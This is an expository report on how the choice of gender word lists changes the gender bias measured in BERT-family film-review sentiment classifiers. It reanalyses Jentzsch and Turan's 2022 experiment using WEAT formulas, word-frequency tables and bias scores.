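# How the choice of gender word lists changes the gender bias measured in text classifiers

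## What gender word lists do in a bias test

A gender word list is a set of male and female words, usually paired, such as *he* and *she* or *uncle* and *aunt*, that researchers use to represent gender when they test a text classifier for bias. In the most direct kind of test, they change the listed words in a text from male to female, or the reverse, and compare the classifier's output on the two versions. Words that aren't on the list stay the same, so the list limits what the test can detect, and two tests of the same classifier can disagree because their lists differ.

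Many of these tests measure bias in sentiment classifiers, which are programs that judge how positive or negative a text is. The output is either a label or a score, for instance from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Developers train these classifiers on texts that have already been rated, and film reviews are a popular source because they come with star ratings. Businesses use sentiment classifiers on product reviews and financial news, and Microsoft and Google both offer ready-made ones to software developers.

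In this report, a classifier has gender bias if its output changes when only the gender words in a text change. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a method for generating test texts automatically, treats the classifier as a function *f* from texts to sentiments and requires *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for any two texts that differ only in a protected feature, such as gender. This is a version of counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues' idea that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The bias concerns the gender of the people a text is about, not the gender of its writer. *Gender Bias in BERT* (Jentzsch and Turan, 2023) makes this distinction in setting up its 2022 experiment on film-review classifiers.

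Researchers differ on how large a change has to be before it counts. Asyrofi and colleagues record a failure when the predicted sentiment differs between the two versions, whereas Jentzsch and Turan record any difference in the score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, make many near-copies of a test sentence by replacing a few words other than the gender word. They then substitute the gender word in each copy and call the classifier biased if the mean prediction changes. They worry that a small test set may contain no sentence in which the bias shows.

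All of these procedures need someone to decide which words carry gender. English marks gender in pronouns, first names, kinship terms, titles and some job names, and a program that rewrites text needs a list of the words to replace and their replacements. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple scheme by Lu and colleagues that used 124 word pairs. It changes "the woman cleaned the kitchen" to "the man cleaned the kitchen" because *man* and *woman* are a listed pair, and would leave the sentence unchanged if they weren't.

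Lu and colleagues swapped gender words to balance the text a program learns from, but swapping can also be used to measure bias. In a counterfactual swap, the tester rewrites a text so that all its listed gender words are male, or all are female, and leaves everything else unchanged. Even the most common words can be hard to swap correctly. *Her* sometimes corresponds to *his* and sometimes to *him*, so a correct swap of "her teacher was proud of her" depends on grammar as well as the list. A list that includes *she* and *queen* but no first names can also turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth".

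### From reaction times to word vectors

The practice of using a few words to represent a whole concept came to this field from psychology. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how strongly a person links two ideas by timing key presses. In their first experiment, 32 students sorted words shown one at a time on a screen. They first used two keys to sort flower names from insect names, then used the same keys to sort pleasant words from unpleasant ones. They then did a mixed task in which, for example, flowers shared a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Finally, they practised with the flower and insect keys reversed and repeated the mixed task that way. They responded about 167 milliseconds faster, on average, when flowers and pleasant words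 shared a key than when insects and pleasant words did, and this difference is the measure of association.

Greenwald and colleagues also varied the length of their lists. Half the students saw 25 words for each category and half saw only five, with no noticeable effect on the result. This is some evidence that short lists are adequate, though the group was small and the contrast between flowers and insects is stark. The students also saw the category names throughout, so they never had to infer the category from words like *rose* and *tulip*. A computer version of the test uses only the words, without category names.

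That version is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) modeled on the IAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. It tests a word embedding, a table that gives each word a vector, meaning a row of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. The embedding they used, GloVe, had 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each, learned from 840 billion words of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions.

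Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

$$\cos(\vec a,\vec b)=\frac{\vec a\cdot\vec b}{\lVert\vec a\rVert\,\lVert\vec b\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The WEAT uses this number in place of the reaction time.

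The test needs four sets of words. Let *X* and *Y* be the two sets under comparison, say male and female words, and let *A* and *B* be the two sets that give the comparison its meaning, say career and family words. Each word *w* in *X* or *Y* gets an association score, which is its average similarity to *A* minus its average similarity to *B*:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

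Let $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ be the average scores in *X* and *Y*, and let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of all the scores together. The effect size is the difference between the two averages, divided by that standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma_s}$$

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives a small worked example. Suppose *he* has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the two words in *A*, and of 0.2 and 0.1 to the two words in *B*. Its association score is the difference between the two averages, 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. Suppose also that *man* scores 0.3, *woman* −0.6 and *she* −0.3.

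The male words average 0.4 and the female words −0.45, a difference of 0.85. The four scores have a mean of −0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.444, so the effect size is 0.85 / 0.444, or about 1.92. This uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of words, here four. The sample version divides by three and gives an effect size of about 1.66. The choice matters for very short lists, but with eight words in each list it changes the result by only about three per cent.

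With the population formula and sets of equal size, the effect size cannot exceed 2. It reaches 2 when all the words in *X* share one score and all the words in *Y* share another. An effect size of 1.92 therefore means the male and female words separate almost perfectly, but it is a poor measure of how strong the associations are. If all four scores were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.92.

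Caliskan and colleagues took their words from the psychological studies they wanted to reproduce, and as a result gender did not have one fixed list even in the founding work. Three of their tests concern it:

| What the test compares with gender | Words that stand for gender | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | First names, such as *John* and *Amy* | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts | General words and pronouns, such as *man*, *girl*, *he* | 1.06 |
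| Science and arts | Mostly family words, such as *uncle* and *grandmother*, with pronouns | 1.24 |

Each test had eight male and eight female words. We cannot attribute the different effect sizes to the gender words, because the words on the other side of the test also changed. Separating the two influences requires an experiment that holds one side fixed. The original study did not need one because it aimed to show that embeddings reproduce known human associations.

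### Targets, attributes and plainer names

The WEAT also takes its terms from the IAT. Greenwald and colleagues called the two things they compared (flowers and insects) the target concepts, and the scale they used (pleasant to unpleasant) the attribute. In the WEAT, *X* and *Y* are the target words and *A* and *B* are the attribute words. Caliskan and colleagues used gender words in both roles, with male and female names as the targets in their career test and male and female terms as the attributes in their mathematics and science tests.

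Later papers differ on whether to call the gender words targets or attributes. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), which extends the WEAT to other languages, defines targets as the words between which bias is to be measured, and gives male and female names as its example. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) and Jentzsch and Turan use the term the same way. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) instead calls the gender words attributes and the neutral words targets. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) also labels its long table of gendered words "Attributes". Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak prefer "protected words" for what others call targets.

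Swapping the two pairs of word sets can change the effect size, even though the words are the same. The numerator stays the same because it combines the same four average similarities, but the denominator changes because it measures the spread among whichever words are used as targets.

For simplicity, this report names the lists after their contents. A *gender list* is the set of male and female words that represents gender in a test. An *evaluative list* is the set of words whose association with gender the test measures, such as pleasant and unpleasant words or career and family words. A WEAT for gender bias needs both lists, and someone has to choose the words on each.

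### From embeddings to classifiers

A biased word embedding affects people only through the programs that people build on it. In a 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues imagine a deliberately crude sentiment classifier that rates each word by its closeness to known positive and negative words and adds up the ratings. In their embedding, European-American names lay closer to pleasant words than African-American names did. A film review that mentioned an actor with a European-American name would therefore score higher than the same review with an African-American name.

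A bias in a word embedding need not produce a proportional bias in a classifier that uses it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish, raised or lowered the bias in their embeddings, and checked whether the bias of the finished application changed with it. The two were fairly well correlated in a handful of conditions, but in most they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The applications were hate-speech detection and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), so the finding may not hold for sentiment. It is still a good reason to test the classifier directly, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend for applications in general.

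Testing a sentiment classifier directly also removes one of the two word list choices. The WEAT needs an evaluative list of pleasant and unpleasant words because an embedding does not rate words as good or bad. A trained sentiment classifier has already learned from thousands of rated reviews to distinguish praise from complaint. Jentzsch and Turan therefore make a male and a female version of each review, score both with the classifier, and take the difference. This procedure uses no career words or pleasant words, so the tester only has to choose the gender list.

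A film-review passage that Asyrofi and colleagues use shows the swap at work. It concerns a character named Jake who, despite "all his knowledge of the great outdoors", walks into danger. The passage ends with this sentence, first in its male and then in its female version:

- "He enters a mine shaft that's leaking with dangerous gas!"
- "She enters a mine shaft that's leaking with dangerous gas!"

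The mine, the gas and the reviewer's opinion are the same in both versions, so a classifier that is unbiased in the sense used here should give both the same score. In the full female version, Jake becomes Julia and *his* knowledge becomes *her* knowledge. *BiasFinder* makes these changes by tracing every expression that refers to the same character. A fixed list of pronouns would change *his* and *he* but leave the name, so the passage would refer to Jake as *she*. A list of only family words would change nothing in the passage, so the two versions would be identical and the measured difference would be zero, however strongly *he* and *she* affect the classifier's score.

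## How a gender list is put together: pronouns, family words and full vocabularies

Bias researchers often use a set of words to represent gender without explaining why they chose those words. Jentzsch and Turan raise this problem in their 2022 paper and built three gender lists of different sizes to run the same experiment with each. The *pronoun list* contains only pronouns. The *WEAT-style list* has 17 pairs and imitates the short lists, mostly of family words, that researchers use in the WEAT. The *full list* has 341 pairs, including the words on the two shorter lists and as many other plainly gendered words as Jentzsch and Turan could collect.

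### What the three lists contain

The size of the pronoun list is unclear. Jentzsch and Turan describe it as five pairs but name only six words: *he*, *she*, *his*, *her*, *him* and *hers*. These make four pairs (*he*/*she*, *his*/*her*, *him*/*her* and *his*/*hers*). *Himself*/*herself* would be a natural fifth pair, but Jentzsch and Turan name those words only in the full list.

The WEAT-style list includes *brothers*, *sisters*, *mothers*, *fathers*, *uncle*, *grandfathers* and *female*. It very probably includes pronouns too, because the WEAT lists it imitates mix them with family words, as the general and family-word lists of Caliskan and colleagues do. This is hard to confirm because Jentzsch and Turan's appendix uses bold type for both the WEAT-style words and the pronouns.

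The number of reviews that each list affects also suggests that the WEAT-style list includes pronouns. With that list, the classifiers typically gave different scores to the two versions of about 73 per cent of the reviews, against about 65 per cent with the pronoun list. *Sentiment analysis with TFLearn*, a programming tutorial, counts the words in a similar set of film reviews. On average, the pronouns occur about four times per review there, while *man*, *woman*, *boy*, *girl* and the common family words together occur only about 1.2 times. A list of such words alone could hardly affect more reviews than the pronouns do. If this is right, a comparison of the two shorter lists sets pronouns against pronouns plus family words, rather than against family words alone.

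The full list grew out of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which had a different purpose. Its goal was to remove gender stereotypes from a word embedding without damaging the meaning of words that are about gender. For example, *nurse* should be equally close to *he* and *she*, but *queen* should stay close to *female*. The paper therefore separates gender-specific words, which have a gender by definition (such as *brother* and *businesswoman*), from gender-neutral ones (such as *flight attendant* and *shoes*).

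Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 gender-specific words and later used a program to extend the list to 1,441. Their method left the listed words unchanged, so an entry did not need a partner of the other gender. Jentzsch and Turan needed partners because they wanted to swap each word with its partner. They started from the 218 words, added terms from their own data and other sources, and left out animal words such as *lion* and *stud* because they were studying bias about people.

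The final list has 685 terms, three more than 341 pairs would give. Part of the excess comes from *bachelor* and *bachelors*, which each appear twice in the appendix with different counts.

### How often the words occur

Jentzsch and Turan also report how often each term occurs in the texts they altered, and the counts are very uneven. *He* occurs 46,634 times, *man* 11,656 times, *god* 5,324 times and *grandfathers* ten times. Of the 685 terms, 404 occur fewer than ten times, and 221 of those never occur.

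| Terms on the full list | Number of terms | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six pronouns of the pronoun list | 6 | 156,800 | 53% |
| *Man*, *woman*, *boy*, *girl*, *guy* and the plurals *men*, *women*, *boys*, *girls*, *guys* | 10 | 50,818 | 17% |
| Other terms with at least ten occurrences | 265 | 90,562 | 30% |
| Terms with one to nine occurrences | 183 | At most 1,647 | Under 1% |
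| Terms with no occurrences | 221 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages for the first three groups are shares of the 298,180 occurrences of terms that appear at least ten times. The rarer terms are too few to change the percentages noticeably.

Each occurrence leads to one swap between the two versions of a text. *He* stays the same in the male version and becomes *she* in the female one. The table therefore also shows which words produce the swaps. The six pronouns account for slightly more than half, the ten most frequent words for about 65 per cent, and the 43 most frequent for 90 per cent. Most of the measurement in a study that uses 341 pairs therefore depends on a few dozen words rather than on a broad sample of gendered English.

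The swaps are also uneven between the sexes, because *he*, *his* and *him* occur 98,972 times and *she*, *her* and *hers* 57,828 times. About 63 per cent of the pronoun swaps are therefore in the female version, and the male version stays closer to what the reviewer wrote. Swaps that make a text read oddly will more often be in the female version too, though *her* is an important exception.

These counts probably combine film reviews with tweets. The tutorial *Sentiment analysis with TFLearn* uses 25,000 reviews, the same number as the experiment, and some of its counts are very close to those in the appendix. *Actors* occurs 4,484 times in the tutorial and 4,349 times in the appendix, and *himself* occurs 2,159 and 2,194 times. But *mom* occurs 366 times in the tutorial and 4,456 times in the appendix, and *guys* occurs 1,303 and 8,070 times. The experiment's code, *bias-bert*, can also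 prepare data from Twitter, which would explain the higher counts. A rough calculation from the tutorial's counts suggests that pronouns make up about three-fifths of the full list's occurrences in reviews alone, so they matter even more there.

### Finding a partner for each word

Swapping gender words requires a partner for each word, and Jentzsch and Turan describe four kinds of difficulty in choosing these partners. One is that some words have several possible partners, such as *lady*, which could correspond to *gentleman* or *lord*. In such cases they took the most likely partner or chose one at random.

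*Her* is a much more common case, occurring 31,303 times against 1,948 for *lady*. It has two partners, *his* and *him*, but a fixed pair allows only one. If the list always turns *her* into *his*, "I liked her" becomes "I liked his". The ratio of *him* to *his* roughly indicates how often this would happen, assuming that people write about women and men in the same grammatical roles. About a third of the uses of *her* should become *him* by the appendix's counts, and closer to a quarter by the tutorial's. These errors occur only in the male version, because both *his* and *him* can usually become *her* without a mistake.

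A program can avoid the errors by working out the grammatical role of each *her*. Lu and colleagues' improved swapping scheme, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues describe, does this. It also doesn't swap a gender word that refers to someone named in the text, so a passage about Elizabeth won't go on to call her *he* and *king*. In a bias test on film reviews, this second rule would leave many pronouns unswapped, because they refer to named actors and characters.

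Other words have no natural counterpart. Jentzsch and Turan paired *guy* with *gal*, and *feminism* with the little-used *masculism*. *Feminism* hardly matters because it occurs only 11 times, but *guy* occurs 5,862 times and *gal* only 159. Swapping *guy* for *gal* replaces an everyday word with a rare and rather dated one, so a classifier may react to the change in tone as well as gender. Jentzsch and Turan call for more research on whether factors other than gender affect the ratings of individual terms.

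Some female words have male counterparts that people also use for women. A woman can be a *manager* or describe herself as *gay*, so Jentzsch and Turan changed such words in only one direction. They replaced *lesbian* with *gay* in the male version but left *gay* unchanged in the female version.

They don't seem to have applied this rule consistently. They swapped *actor*, *actors*, *host*, *mayor*, *conductor* and *ambassador*, although people also use these words for women. *Actors* alone occurs 4,349 times. The natural swap turns a review's "the actors were terrible" into "the actresses were terrible", which no longer criticizes the men in the cast. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the same pair as an example of how English treats the male form as the default and marks the female one.

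The last of the four difficulties is that some gender words have other meanings. *Miss* can be a title or a verb. Jentzsch and Turan either went by the more frequent meaning or, where that was unclear, left the word out. *Miss* isn't among their frequent terms, so they evidently left it out, but they kept several words that are just as ambiguous:

- *God* occurs 5,324 times and *goddess* only 78. Many of these uses are probably exclamations such as "oh my god".
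- *Count* occurs 932 times and *countess* 27, so most uses of *count* are probably the ordinary verb or noun and not the title.
- *Giant* occurs 725 times, and reviewers often use it as an adjective, as in "a giant spider".
- *Host* occurs 405 times and can be a verb, as in "to host a party".
- *Beard* occurs 141 times. It's associated with men, but it has no female equivalent.

Swapping one of these words can make one version nonsense and leave the other intact, so the difference in score partly measures how the classifier reacts to nonsense. These five words and their plurals account for less than 3 per cent of all swaps, but nearly 6 per cent of the swaps that the full list adds to the pronoun list. They are too few to dominate the full list's results, though they could matter when the differences in score are very small.

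Words for couples cause a different problem. The swap gives every listed word the same gender, so pairing the words differently can't solve it. With the full list, "he argued with his wife" becomes "he argued with his husband" in the male version and "she argued with her wife" in the female one, so both couples are same-sex. The pronoun list doesn't change *wife*, so the male version describes a man with a wife and the female version a woman with a wife. Any difference in score between those versions could reflect the classifier's reaction to same-sex couples as well as to women. Such cases aren't rare, since *wife*, *husband*, *boyfriend* and *girlfriend* occur more than 7,000 times in the appendix's counts.

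### What all three lists leave out

None of the three lists contains ordinary first names, which are common in film reviews. In *Sentiment analysis with TFLearn*, *John* occurs 2,208 times, slightly more often than *wife* or *father*. Male names stay in the female version of a review, as Jake does in the mine-shaft passage, and this weakens the swap because the text then contains evidence of both genders. But changing the names would also cause problems, because many of them belong to real actors and directors. If a classifier has learned something about Robert De Niro, its output might change because his name is missing rather than because the gender is different.

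*Mrs* is also missing from Jentzsch and Turan's frequent terms, although the list includes *mr* and *ms*, and *mrs* appears 260 times in the tutorial's reviews. The male version of a review can therefore still refer to Mrs Smith.

The lists have no non-binary terms either. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that their method assumes two genders and does not reflect real diversity. They argue that gender-neutral language was not yet established enough to include, and that the binary is still worth studying because it is tied to real discrimination. Including *they*, the most familiar non-binary pronoun in English, is also difficult in practice because most uses of it are plural, and a simple word list can't separate those from the ones that refer to a single person.

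Finally, a text can convey gender through its subject matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite Wikipedia research that found *baseball* is more common in articles about men and *husband* in articles about women. *Husband* is a male word on a gender list, but it often indicates that the text is about a woman.

*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) shows how many words can signal gender. It reports which words became less likely when its method changed texts from male to female. The top thirty include *he*, *his* and *mr*, but also 14 male first names and the words *engineer* and *developer*. The words that became more likely include *nurses*, *parenting* and *maternity*.

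A bias test need not swap all these words. If a tester changes *engineer* to *nurse*, the two versions differ in the person's job as well as in gender, so a difference in score may have nothing to do with gender. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) similarly distinguishes words that state gender explicitly, such as *woman*, from stereotyped words, such as *nurse*. Leaving out topic words is therefore easier to defend than leaving out names, but the classifier can often still detect the original gender from them. For example, the male version of a review about a pregnancy still describes a pregnancy.

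### Other long lists in use

Other researchers have made different choices on these points. Many of their lists are used to alter a model's training text so that male and female words appear in more equal numbers. An odd word pair probably does little harm in a large body of training text, but it directly affects the score in a bias test.

*De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) treats *manager* and *manageress* as an ordinary pair, so it replaces every *manager* in the text with *manageress*, a swap Jentzsch and Turan avoided. The paper's list also includes animals, such as *boars* and *sows*, and pairs the singular *baron* with the plural *baronesses*.

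*Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) adds first names from US Social Security statistics, in pairs such as *Liam* and *Olivia*, *Noah* and *Emma*, and *John* and *Grace*. The names fill the largest gap in Jentzsch and Turan's lists but bring back the problem of words with other meanings, since *grace* is also an ordinary noun. Some names, such as *Avery* and *Riley*, are common for both boys and girls. The list pairs *his* with *her* and, separately, *hers* with *his*. This gives *hers* a partner but still doesn't specify when *her* should become *him*.

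Even a long list leaves some texts unchanged. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) used word lists that Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, with some additions, and produced altered versions of about 78 per cent of its training texts.

*GKnow* (2026), which studies how language models handle gender as a fact and as a stereotype, takes its gendered nouns from a 2022 list by Bartl and Leavy that has similar problems. The list pairs both *friar* and *monk* with *nun*, so replacing *nun* with a male word requires choosing between them. It also pairs *bachelor* with *spinster*, which match in definition but not in tone, because *spinster* is often an insult.

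*GKnow* compares pairs of prompts that must contain the same number of tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text. When a word and its natural partner differ in token count, *GKnow* uses another gendered noun that fits, so the choice of words depends partly on how the model splits them.

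## Sixty-three film-review classifiers measured with three lists

Jentzsch and Turan presented their experiment in July 2022 at a workshop on gender bias in language processing. They measured the same film-review classifiers with all three lists, so their results show how much the score depends on the list. They also varied the language model behind the classifier and the reviews it learned from, so readers can compare the effect of the list with the effects of the model and the reviews.

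### Models, reviews and training data

The reviews come from the IMDB Large Movie Review Dataset, a public collection of 50,000 user reviews, half for training and half for testing. Reviews with four stars or fewer out of ten count as negative, and those with seven or more count as positive. The labelled collection leaves out reviews with ratings in between. Jentzsch and Turan removed punctuation and capital letters before using the texts.

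Each classifier began as a pretrained language model, which is a network that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, here mainly books and Wikipedia. Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned these models, which means that they continued the training on film reviews until the model could tell praise from complaint. They used seven models from the BERT family, all of them several years old now and very small by current standards:

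- BERT, the original model, in a base and a large size
- DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT
- RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, in a base and a large size
- ALBERT, a variant with far fewer parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns), in a base and a large size

A classifier's gender bias might come from the film reviews or from its pretraining. To separate these sources, Jentzsch and Turan trained some classifiers on unaltered reviews and others on altered ones. One alteration deleted every word on a gender list. The other included each review twice, once with its listed words all male and once with them all female. This balances the genders exactly but doubles the training set from 25,000 to 50,000 texts.

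Jentzsch and Turan made both alterations separately for each of the three lists. They therefore trained seven classifiers from each pretrained model: one on unaltered reviews, three on reviews with words removed and three on balanced reviews. That makes 49 classifiers across the seven pretrained models, which matches the settings in *bias-bert*, the experiment's code. The paper reports 63 because it counts each of the seven unaltered classifiers three times, once for each list. They measured each of the other 42 only with the list used to alter its training reviews.

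Only the seven unaltered classifiers show the effect of changing only the list, because in the other results a different list also means a different classifier. Jentzsch and Turan tried using one list for training and another for measurement. They report that the scores changed only marginally, but give no figures.

### Total bias and absolute bias

For the measurement, each classifier scored the male and female versions of all 25,000 test reviews from 0 to 1. Let $m_i$ be the score of the male version of review $i$, $f_i$ the score of the female version and $N$ the number of reviews. The total bias is the average difference:

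$$\text{total bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-f_i)$$

A positive total bias means that the male versions scored higher on average, and a negative one that the female versions did. The absolute bias ignores the direction of each difference and averages only its size:

$$\text{absolute bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert m_i-f_i\rvert$$

Suppose a classifier gives these scores to three reviews:

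| Review | Male version | Female version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .91 | .88 | +.03 |
| B | .35 | .37 | −.02 |
| C | .62 | .63 | −.01 |

The differences add up to zero, so the total bias is 0. The absolute bias is (.03 + .02 + .01) / 3 = .02. This classifier leans towards neither gender overall, but its score changes every time the gender does. Jentzsch and Turan report both measures for this reason. The total bias is never larger in size than the absolute bias, and the two are equal in size only if no two differences have opposite signs.

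If a fourth review contained no listed words, its difference would be zero, and the absolute bias given by the formula would fall from .02 to .015. The paper's main table departs from the formula by averaging over only the reviews whose score changed, which would still give .02 in this example. Jentzsch and Turan report both averages in their appendix. The scores below come from the main table unless otherwise noted.

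### Scores under the three lists

These are the results for the seven classifiers that learned from unaltered reviews:

| Pretrained model | Absolute bias, pronoun list | Absolute bias, WEAT-style list | Absolute bias, full list | Total bias, pronoun list | Total bias, WEAT-style list | Total bias, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | .0021 | .0035 | .0047 | +.0009 | +.0004 | +.0016 |
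| BERT base | .0025 | .0037 | .0056 | +.0013 | +.0015 | +.0035 |
| BERT large | .0031 | .0069 | .0082 | −.0016 | −.0032 | +.0009 |
| RoBERTa base | .0024 | .0031 | .0036 | +.0016 | +.0016 | +.0020 |
| RoBERTa large | .0024 | .0039 | .0044 | +.0015 | +.0025 | +.0023 |
| ALBERT base | .0037 | .0093 | .0089 | +.0011 | +.0002 | −.0023 |
| ALBERT large | .0086 | .0155 | .0172 | +.0086 | +.0130 | +.0137 |

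The absolute bias rises with the length of the list in six of the seven rows, and the full list gives between 1.5 and 2.7 times the score of the pronoun list. ALBERT base is the exception, because its score falls slightly from the WEAT-style list to the full list. This exception disappears in the averages over all 25,000 reviews. On the pronoun, WEAT-style and full lists, ALBERT base scores .0024, .0068 and .0074, DistilBERT .0014, .0026 and .0039, and ALBERT large .0056, .0113 and .0143.

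The classifiers with altered training reviews show much the same rise. Each cell gives the absolute bias and then the total bias:

| Pretrained model | Pronouns removed | WEAT-style words removed | Full list removed | Pronouns balanced | WEAT-style words balanced | Full list balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | .0022 / +.0010 | .0037 / −.0015 | .0045 / +.0008 | .0022 / −.0012 | .0027 / −.0008 | .0052 / −.0003 |
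| BERT base | .0036 / +.0031 | .0038 / +.0020 | .0060 / +.0041 | .0023 / −.0000 | .0027 / −.0002 | .0055 / +.0005 |
| BERT large | .0050 / +.0046 | .0048 / −.0011 | .0095 / +.0042 | .0035 / +.0011 | .0056 / +.0034 | .0101 / +.0015 |
| RoBERTa base | .0024 / +.0009 | .0028 / +.0007 | .0038 / +.0010 | .0021 / −.0002 | .0023 / +.0002 | .0027 / +.0000 |
| RoBERTa large | .0025 / +.0015 | .0039 / +.0023 | .0043 / +.0021 | .0020 / +.0004 | .0028 / +.0004 | .0041 / +.0018 |
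| ALBERT base | .0029 / −.0004 | .0082 / −.0044 | .0080 / +.0009 | .0054 / +.0021 | .0131 / −.0034 | .0071 / −.0014 |
| ALBERT large | .0049 / +.0034 | .0074 / −.0032 | .0114 / −.0032 | .0016 / −.0008 | .0091 / −.0009 | .0101 / +.0034 |

Seven models and three kinds of training make 21 combinations. In 17 of them, the absolute bias rises from the pronoun list to the WEAT-style list and again to the full list. The exceptions are all three ALBERT base combinations and BERT large with words removed. The full list gives a higher score than the pronoun list in all 21. The averages over all reviews rise at both steps in every combination except ALBERT base with balanced training.

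Jentzsch and Turan conclude that pronouns, family words and other gendered nouns all carry bias, and that all three lists are generally suitable for measuring it. But they warn that the lists give very different results, which makes the experimental setup crucial to whether a result is valid. A bias score from one study therefore can't be compared with a score from another study that used a different list. For example, ALBERT base scores .0037 on the pronoun list, about the same as RoBERTa base on the full list, but ALBERT base scores higher whenever both are measured with the same list.

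Comparisons between models are more reliable when they use the same list. Among the unaltered classifiers, ALBERT large has the highest absolute bias with all three lists, followed by ALBERT base and BERT large. Only the four lowest scores, which are close together, change order. DistilBERT has the lowest score with the pronoun list, but RoBERTa base has the lowest with the other two.

### When the direction reverses

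Jentzsch and Turan say little about how the list affects the direction of the bias. For two of the seven unaltered classifiers, it decides which gender comes out ahead:

| Classifier and list | Total bias | Reviews with a higher male score | Reviews with a higher female score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, pronoun list | −.0016 | 6,020 | 10,287 |
| BERT large, WEAT-style list | −.0032 | 7,986 | 10,329 |
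| BERT large, full list | +.0009 | 11,633 | 9,128 |
| ALBERT base, pronoun list | +.0011 | 10,811 | 5,481 |
| ALBERT base, WEAT-style list | +.0002 | 10,600 | 7,710 |
| ALBERT base, full list | −.0023 | 11,645 | 9,112 |

(The counts correct what seems to be a slip in the paper's appendix, where the headings for unchanged reviews and for higher male scores have changed places. The published averages only work out if the last of the three columns counts the unchanged reviews.)

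BERT large appears to rate texts about women more favourably when tested with either of the short lists, but texts about men more favourably when tested with the full list on the same reviews. All six results in the table reached the strictest threshold of the paper's significance test, so the test would not have revealed that the direction of the measured bias depends on the list.

For BERT large, the reversal appears both in the average difference and in which version scores higher for most reviews. For ALBERT base, it appears only in the average, and most of the changed reviews score higher in the male version with every list. With the full list, the differences in favour of the female version are fewer but about twice as large, averaging roughly .013 against .006.

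The ALBERT base reversal is also weaker evidence because that classifier labelled only 69 per cent of the test reviews correctly. It found 93 per cent of the positive reviews, but only 63 per cent of the reviews it called positive were positive. These figures imply that it called nearly three-quarters of all reviews positive, when only half are. The BERT large reversal is harder to dismiss because that classifier had an accuracy of 80.5 per cent, close to that of most of the others.

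The other five classifiers gave higher average scores to the male versions with all three lists, but their total bias varied in size. RoBERTa base hardly changed, going from +.0016 to +.0020, while BERT base went from +.0013 to +.0035. DistilBERT's total bias fell by more than half from the pronoun list to the WEAT-style list even though its absolute bias rose by two-thirds, so a longer list doesn't increase every bias measurement by the same factor.

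With the pronoun list, ALBERT large's total and absolute bias are both .0086, so score differences in opposite directions barely cancel out. The male version scored higher in 14,075 of the 16,195 reviews whose score changed. With the WEAT-style list, ALBERT base has a higher absolute bias of .0093, but its total bias is only .0002, which alone would make it look like the fairest of the seven models.

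Across the whole experiment, 41 of the results that Jentzsch and Turan call highly significant favour the male versions and 16 favour the female versions. These counts include each classifier trained on unaltered reviews three times. Of the 21 results from those classifiers, 18 favour the male versions. Thirteen of the 16 results favouring the female versions come from classifiers trained on altered reviews.

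A sentiment classifier could plausibly favor either men or women. *Bias Beyond English* (2023), which applied counterfactual tests to sentiment classifiers in four languages, notes that a classifier may link men with violence and aggression as well as with competence. Jentzsch and Turan suspect that the direction of the bias depends on the scenario in each review, and suggest examining individual reviews to find out.

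### Training data and pretrained models

Jentzsch and Turan conclude that altering the training reviews made no considerable difference. Their results support this for the absolute bias, which averages .0059 over all models and lists with unaltered reviews, .0050 with words removed and .0049 with balanced reviews. This small decline comes from ALBERT large. Without that model, all three averages are between .0045 and .0046.

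The total bias follows a different pattern. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is .0031 with unaltered reviews, .0022 with words removed and .0011 with balanced reviews. Without ALBERT large, balancing still reduces it from .0017 to about .0010.

The significance results show the same pattern, since all six results that were not highly significant come from balanced training. The paper describes 57 of the 63 results as highly significant but names only five of the six exceptions. The sixth is BERT large with pronoun-balanced training, which reached only the weakest of the three thresholds. The paper's closing claim that all the classifiers showed highly significant bias therefore contradicts its own tables.

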